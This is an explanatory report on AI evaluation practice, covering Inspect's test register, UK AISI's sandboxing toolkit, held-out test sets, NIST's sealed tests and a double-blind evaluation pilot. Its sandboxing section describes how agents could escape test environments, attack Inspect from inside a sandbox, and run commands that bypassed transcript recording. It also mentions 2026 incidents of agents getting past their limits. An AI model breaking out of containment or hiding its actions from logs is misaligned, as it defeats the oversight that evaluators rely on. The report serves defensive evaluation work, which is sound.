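| Comparison with the original test's score | Expected, within 5 per cent | Not among the listed checks |
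| Review | Maintainers reviewed the code and read logs | Automatic checks and a review by Anthropic's Claude |
| Repairs | In the shared package | In the author's code, followed by an update to the register |

According to the Inspect Evals guide to the register, Claude checks that the task exists, that the code has a dataset and a scorer, and that the description matches what the code does. It also looks for security problems such as hidden cryptocurrency mining or attempts to steal passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude's objections, including those about security.

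These checks can catch a broken or malicious submission, but a test can pass them all and still give wrong scores. Claude doesn't review a change if the author edits only the results reported in the register. The maintainers plan to show how well each test meets their standards, which would help users choose, but users would still have to decide what level is acceptable.

Each entry in the register specifies an exact version, so authors can't quietly change a listed test, and updating one test can't break another. But when an author fixes a fault, people who follow the register's instructions keep getting the old code until somebody updates the entry. If an author deletes the repository, people may not be able to get the code at all. With the register, the collection therefore relies less on one team and more on many authors, some of whom will lose interest.

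The looser standards may also make the collection less uniform, which would partly address the worry about monocultures. An individual can now list an unusual test without first persuading the maintainers that it is established.

In May 2026 the maintainers welcomed fixes to existing tests from anyone, but by September they had limited code changes to approved contributors. This reduces the time spent reviewing strangers' code, which Arcadia had described as a large part of the work, and makes it harder for an attacker to insert a harmful change. The logs that other users upload help the maintainers judge how serious a fault is, but an outsider who has a working fix must wait for an approved contributor to make it. Apollo Research foresaw a similar problem when it adopted Inspect, because outside maintainers may have other priorities.

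### Containing the models under test

A fault in a sandbox can do more harm than a wrong score, because the model may be running hacking tools. UK AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit offers different strengths of isolation, so that testers can match the protection to the risk. The accompanying guide, which AISI calls a sandboxing protocol, separates three questions:

- Tooling: which tools may the model use, and may it run code at all?
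- Host: how hard would it be for the model to break out of the sandbox and into the computer that runs it?
- Network: which other systems, including the internet, can the model reach?

A test can need strong protection on one of these and little on another. An agent that repairs software has to run code but may not need the internet, and the SWE-bench test in Inspect Evals blocks internet access by default. An agent that researches a topic online needs the internet but may not need to run code.

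The toolkit has three plug-ins. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with. It runs containers, which separate programs from each other but share the core of the host's operating system. The Kubernetes plug-in manages larger groups of containers and can simulate more complex environments. The Proxmox plug-in is for high-risk tests and uses virtual machines, which are usually harder to escape than containers because each has its own operating system. Inspect's *llms guide* also lists Modal and Vagrant, and developers can connect other systems.

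UK AISI expects senior managers and technical leads to choose the protection together, case by case. When it released the toolkit, its main concern was that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. It was also running more tests of whether agents could deliberately escape, and researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes. In 2026 several AI agents got past the limits of their test environments. These incidents show why containment matters, but they aren't evidence that publishing sandbox code caused the failures.

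Other teams can download the toolkit without adopting the institute's decision process. Inspect can run a model's code directly on the tester's computer, with no real isolation. Claude's security review rejects registered tests that run model-written code this way unless a maintainer overrules it, but nobody reviews the tests people run privately. Free software makes it easier for inexperienced teams to run dangerous tests, but it also gives them better sandboxes than they would probably build themselves.

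The argument for publishing defences is that more people can find and repair their weaknesses. UK AISI repaired several in October 2026. Inspect had been unpacking archives on the tester's machine, outside the sandbox, even though an agent could control the archives and they could fill the disk. By default, Docker sandboxes had allowed a test to give the agent write access to folders on that machine. UK AISI also stopped agents' commands from bypassing the recording of the transcript. That weakness could have made the evidence less reliable too, because a reviewer who searches transcripts for cheating can't find commands that Inspect failed to record.

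The changelog doesn't record who discovered these weaknesses, so they may not have been found through public scrutiny. UK AISI's own staff could have found and fixed them even if the software had been private. But publication let other users learn that they needed to update.

It also let attackers learn what to try on anyone who hadn't updated. A team that reproduces a September test with exactly the September software brings the old weaknesses back. The safest compromise is probably to run the old version inside a separate virtual machine that can't reach anything valuable. This keeps the original code, although a test that needs the internet would be harder to repeat.

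The model being tested could also attack the software. It may have seen Inspect's code in training, and UK AISI has acknowledged that agents may one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox by injecting commands into it. A model that knows how Inspect reads files or passes messages would have a better idea of where to start an attack. Keeping the code secret would give limited protection, though, because Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox are widely used public products, and a capable agent can explore its surroundings. High-risk tests need a sandbox that stays secure even when the model knows how it works.

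On balance, the case for publishing the general sandbox code is stronger than the case against it. The case for publishing is weaker for an institute's own configuration, such as its passwords, network addresses and the alarms that alert staff to a misbehaving agent. Other teams don't need these details to repeat a test, and an attacker could use them directly.

Evaluation software can also help people build dangerous models. Abbas and colleagues call evaluation tools "inherently dual-use", because developers could use them to improve a model's harmful abilities. An automatic scorer makes this fairly simple, because a developer can let a model attempt hacking exercises many times, train it on the attempts that score well, and repeat.

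Abbas and colleagues say they reduce this risk by concentrating on safety-relevant tests and working closely with AI safety organisations. Neither measure restricts who can download the software, and a malicious developer would find tests of dangerous abilities the most useful. However, Abbas and colleagues give no example of such misuse, and a developer with the skill and computing power to train a model this way could probably write their own basic framework. Good exercises with reliable scoring are harder to produce, so withholding particular tests would probably slow such a developer more than withholding Inspect.

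## Can tests stay secret and results still be checked?

When an institute withholds a test, attackers can't learn from it and models can't memorise it, but outsiders can't look for its faults either. In its guidance on ISED's website, the Canadian institute makes publication the default and names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to keep back:

- datasets with dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons
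- findings that would help an attacker, such as working methods for getting past a model's safeguards
- test sets that could end up in the training data of later models.

Evaluators who withhold a dangerous dataset should still publish how they created and validated it, along with a general description and perhaps some artificial examples.

### Who gets to see what

The Canadian institute divides readers into the public, trusted bodies such as governments and other safety institutes, and the developers of the tested system. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, uses a similar scheme for tests of biological knowledge.

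| Audience | ISED | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Research question, general method, a sample question, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted bodies | Methods of getting past safeguards and, after vetting, dangerous datasets | Full threat models, detailed methods and the main elicitation techniques |
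| The developer and others who protect the system | Detailed findings, including weaknesses | Specific weaknesses and private datasets |

The Canadian institute expects evaluators to publish unless they have a reason not to, while the Forum would share information more widely only if it were highly confident that doing so was safe. This caution is understandable in biology, but it also suits the Forum's member companies, which have commercial reasons to publish less.

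The Forum would generally share elicitation techniques only within trusted networks, which makes results harder to judge, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. It acknowledges that many experts favour publishing the techniques, and suggests that evaluators could at least report how many hours they spent on elicitation. Some experts also want more openness whenever a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence on its own that it lacks the ability.

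Who should see the material also depends on why it is secret. The Forum would let developers see private datasets when they need them for a decision. This makes sense if the danger is that criminals might read the questions, but if the danger is contamination, developers are the worst people to share them with, because they train the models.

### What a held-out set can show

To deal with contamination, the Canadian institute proposes that evaluators publish only part of a test and keep the rest secret. A model that does much better on the public items may have learned them in training.

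Suppose a tester writes 400 questions, publishes 300 chosen at random and keeps 100. A year later, a new model gets 80 per cent of the public questions right and 68 per cent of the held-out ones. The gap is 12 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 300 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.052

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 2 to 22 points. The tester has fairly good evidence of a gap but can't tell whether it is small or large.

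A smaller held-out set might not show even that. With 17 right answers out of 25 held-out questions, the score is still 68 per cent, but the interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +31 points. Publishing more questions wouldn't help much, because the held-out score would remain uncertain. To detect a true gap of five points four times out of five, the tester would need about 1,100 questions in each part. Agent tests rarely have close to that many tasks. If a tester split a 40-task test, the size of Cybench, in half and a model got the same two percentages, the margin of error on the gap would be about 27 points either way.

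A gap can also have causes other than contamination, such as harder questions in the held-out set. If the tester chooses the public questions at random, the two sets are unlikely to differ much in difficulty. The tester can also run an older model whose training ended before the questions came out. If that model shows a similar gap, contamination probably isn't the cause.

Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on the public questions can also raise the held-out score, so a model may have trained on them even if there is no gap between its two scores. The Canadian institute argues for holding back a large proportion of a test because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material. It says the right amount is an open question and thinks impartial third parties, such as the members of the international network, are well placed to keep the held-out sets.

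### NIST's sealed tests

NIST started a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme. According to the road map (NIST, 2026), "data providers" give NIST an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. "Model providers" submit models, and NIST tests them without giving the model providers the data. Participation is voluntary.

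The planned public leaderboard lists each model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty. It doesn't include the questions or the models' answers, so outsiders won't be able to repeat the marking. NIST could repeat the marking if somebody challenged a result, provided it kept the answers.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, none of which tests for dangerous capabilities. In each, the model receives text and images and replies in text. One has 641 trials on the control of quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome. The third has 3,000 trials in which the model has to recognise public safety events in images.

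The programme has also barely begun. At launch it had results from only one model, listed as "Example Model 1", so it can't yet show how well sealed testing works when rival companies care about the ranking. NIST promises in its question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, an official category for sensitive material that isn't classified. But the road map lists enough security for data in that category as a goal for the finished programme, so it is unclear how much of this protection exists today.

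### Secrets on both sides

Under NIST's arrangement, a company has to hand over its model. That is easy if the model's weights are downloadable, but a company that keeps its weights secret may refuse. If the evaluator uses the company's own service instead, the company receives every question. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private questions away from commercial services.

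Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. They give each party a private set P, which it wants to hide from the other, and a required set R, which it needs from the other. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

P(owner) ∩ R(evaluator) and P(evaluator) ∩ R(owner)

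In the first overlap, the owner wants to protect the model's weights and design, but an evaluator can test more thoroughly with access to them. The second is less obvious, because the owner doesn't directly need to read the test questions. The owner does need to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling secrets safely, and the simplest way to check is to watch the evaluator work.

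Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators may need to hide their methods as well as their questions. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which carmakers knew the emissions test procedure in such detail that they could write software to detect an official test from signals such as steering-wheel position and speed. An AI company wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and controls the system under test.

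Companies can promise not to store an evaluator's prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that the evaluator could verify this. Because most external testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can also decline to take part. One possible solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets, a role that NIST could play if companies trusted it with their models. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using special hardware so that neither side has to show its secrets to anyone.

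### The double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind announced a live trial of that approach on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, software for working on data that its owners keep private. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, which maintains the safety benchmark AILuminate.

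The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for the test.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
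3. Both parties ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anybody alters the software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise with.
5. Each party uploads its real code and material, and can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
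7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on beforehand.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand and later decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then marked. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

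According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the answers either. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI shared its findings with Google confidentially and that the partners published no score for the model. The pilot therefore tested a way of keeping secrets, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model is.

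### What the hardware proves

Each chip in the enclave's processor signs the fingerprint with secret numbers put there at the factory. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The fingerprint covers each layer of software as it loads, from the lowest-level firmware to the test application.

A fingerprint shows only that a particular program is running. To learn what the program does, an outsider needs its source code and a way to rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. If all of this works, a cloud company can't read the data or swap the program unless it colludes with the chip's manufacturer or someone finds a flaw in the hardware or the trusted software.

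Trask and colleagues report several ways the pilot fell short of this standard. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions from the model's code would have taken too much engineering work, so the partners couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't reproduce the exact builds without private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, the report that carries the fingerprint.

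These gaps matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. The hardware is designed to protect customers from a cloud company that might spy on them, and AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from that very company. The pilot probably protected well against accidents, such as a prompt ending up in a server log that Google later used for training. It protected less well against a company determined to cheat, although there is no sign that Google tried.

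Running the test on a different company's cloud would separate the two roles. UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined did this in a small 2024 trial, which MINT Research says ran on Microsoft's cloud. But they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. Bucknall and colleagues add that the evaluator could see the model's architecture.

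Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that the weights Google uploaded were the same as those behind its public service. Without such a check, a company could in principle submit a safer version for testing than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about the model, and think cryptography might eventually make it possible to prove that the tested and released versions match.

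The method also has to work for larger models. Flash Lite, which Google describes as the fastest and cheapest model in its Gemini 2.5 family, ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The largest models need many connected processors, and Trask and colleagues say the next step is to make the method work on them. Citing Nvidia's measurements, they put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, and they say the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review. An agent test that needs the internet would be harder still, because the enclave protects the prompts partly by blocking outgoing messages.

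### Is the secret test any good?

If a company can't see a test, it can't point out the test's faults. In AVERI's part of the pilot, Google couldn't read the answers and so couldn't challenge the marking. The public has to rely on AVERI's skill and independence. AVERI's executive director, Miles Brundage, said it took no payment for the work. It does accept free use of models from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind, the kind of relationship the Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose.

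Bucknall and colleagues find the argument for public scrutiny compelling, but reply that transparency can be partial. Evaluators could keep tests that bear on national security private and be more open about the rest. An independent body could also accredit evaluators who meet a certain standard. Accreditation would help readers decide which evaluators to trust, but it wouldn't guarantee that every test those evaluators write is good.

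An evaluator that keeps its methods secret also loses some of the company's help. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model and let them keep their methods secret. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the company already knows, but they would remain more independent.

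Evaluators can let the public judge part of a secret test by publishing sample questions. The Frontier Model Forum asks for one sample, with dangerous details removed. A single question shows the format and perhaps the difficulty, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about how many questions are faulty. If one question in 20 has a serious fault, a single question drawn at random has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, while a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that is. The evaluator would have to draw the sample at random, since otherwise it could publish only its best questions. MLCommons released 1,200 demonstration prompts for AILuminate, which has more than 24,000 in all. That is enough to reveal common faults if the released prompts resemble the rest, but the closer the resemblance, the more useful they are for training a model to pass the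 test.

If the evaluator released the whole test after retiring it, outsiders could check everything, including the original answers. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts so that it can replace those in use, and a benchmark that rotates prompts this way could publish the old ones without spoiling the new ones. The evaluator could also publish a fingerprint of the questions, answers and marks on the day of the test, so that anyone could later confirm that the released files were unchanged.

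The check would come too late to affect the original decision to release a model, but an evaluator who knows that outsiders will eventually read the test has a reason to be careful, and a fault found late can still lead to better tests. Retiring a test may not make dangerous material any safer to publish. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them or after a set time, such as 12 months, but accurate instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous years later.

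Experts can review dangerous tests confidentially. They could read the questions, try the scorer, examine some transcripts and publish a verdict without revealing the details. But their approval shouldn't be taken as proof that a test is sound, because the engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified missed many serious faults. OpenAI later found those faults by examining problems that a strong model kept failing, so reviewers of a secret test would probably learn more from the results than from the questions alone.

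A second trusted institute could go further by running the test itself, but every additional institute that holds a secret test makes a leak more likely. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, thinks the British and American institutes should share infrastructure such as Inspect with the rest of the international network by default. She puts detailed test methods in a "gray area", where an institute should decide case by case whether to share them, because a leak could show criminals how to draw out the abilities the test measures.

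The risk may still be worth taking. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes found the faults behind their different GSM8K scores by exchanging code and transcripts, and trusted institutes could do the same with a secret test. Thurnherr shares the worry about monocultures and says that several institutes should scrutinise some results. A second institute could reduce both risks by writing its own test of the same ability. The institutes wouldn't have to exchange any dangerous questions, and if they reached the same conclusion, it would be less likely to be the result of a fault in one test. If they disagreed, they might still have to show each other their tests to find out why.
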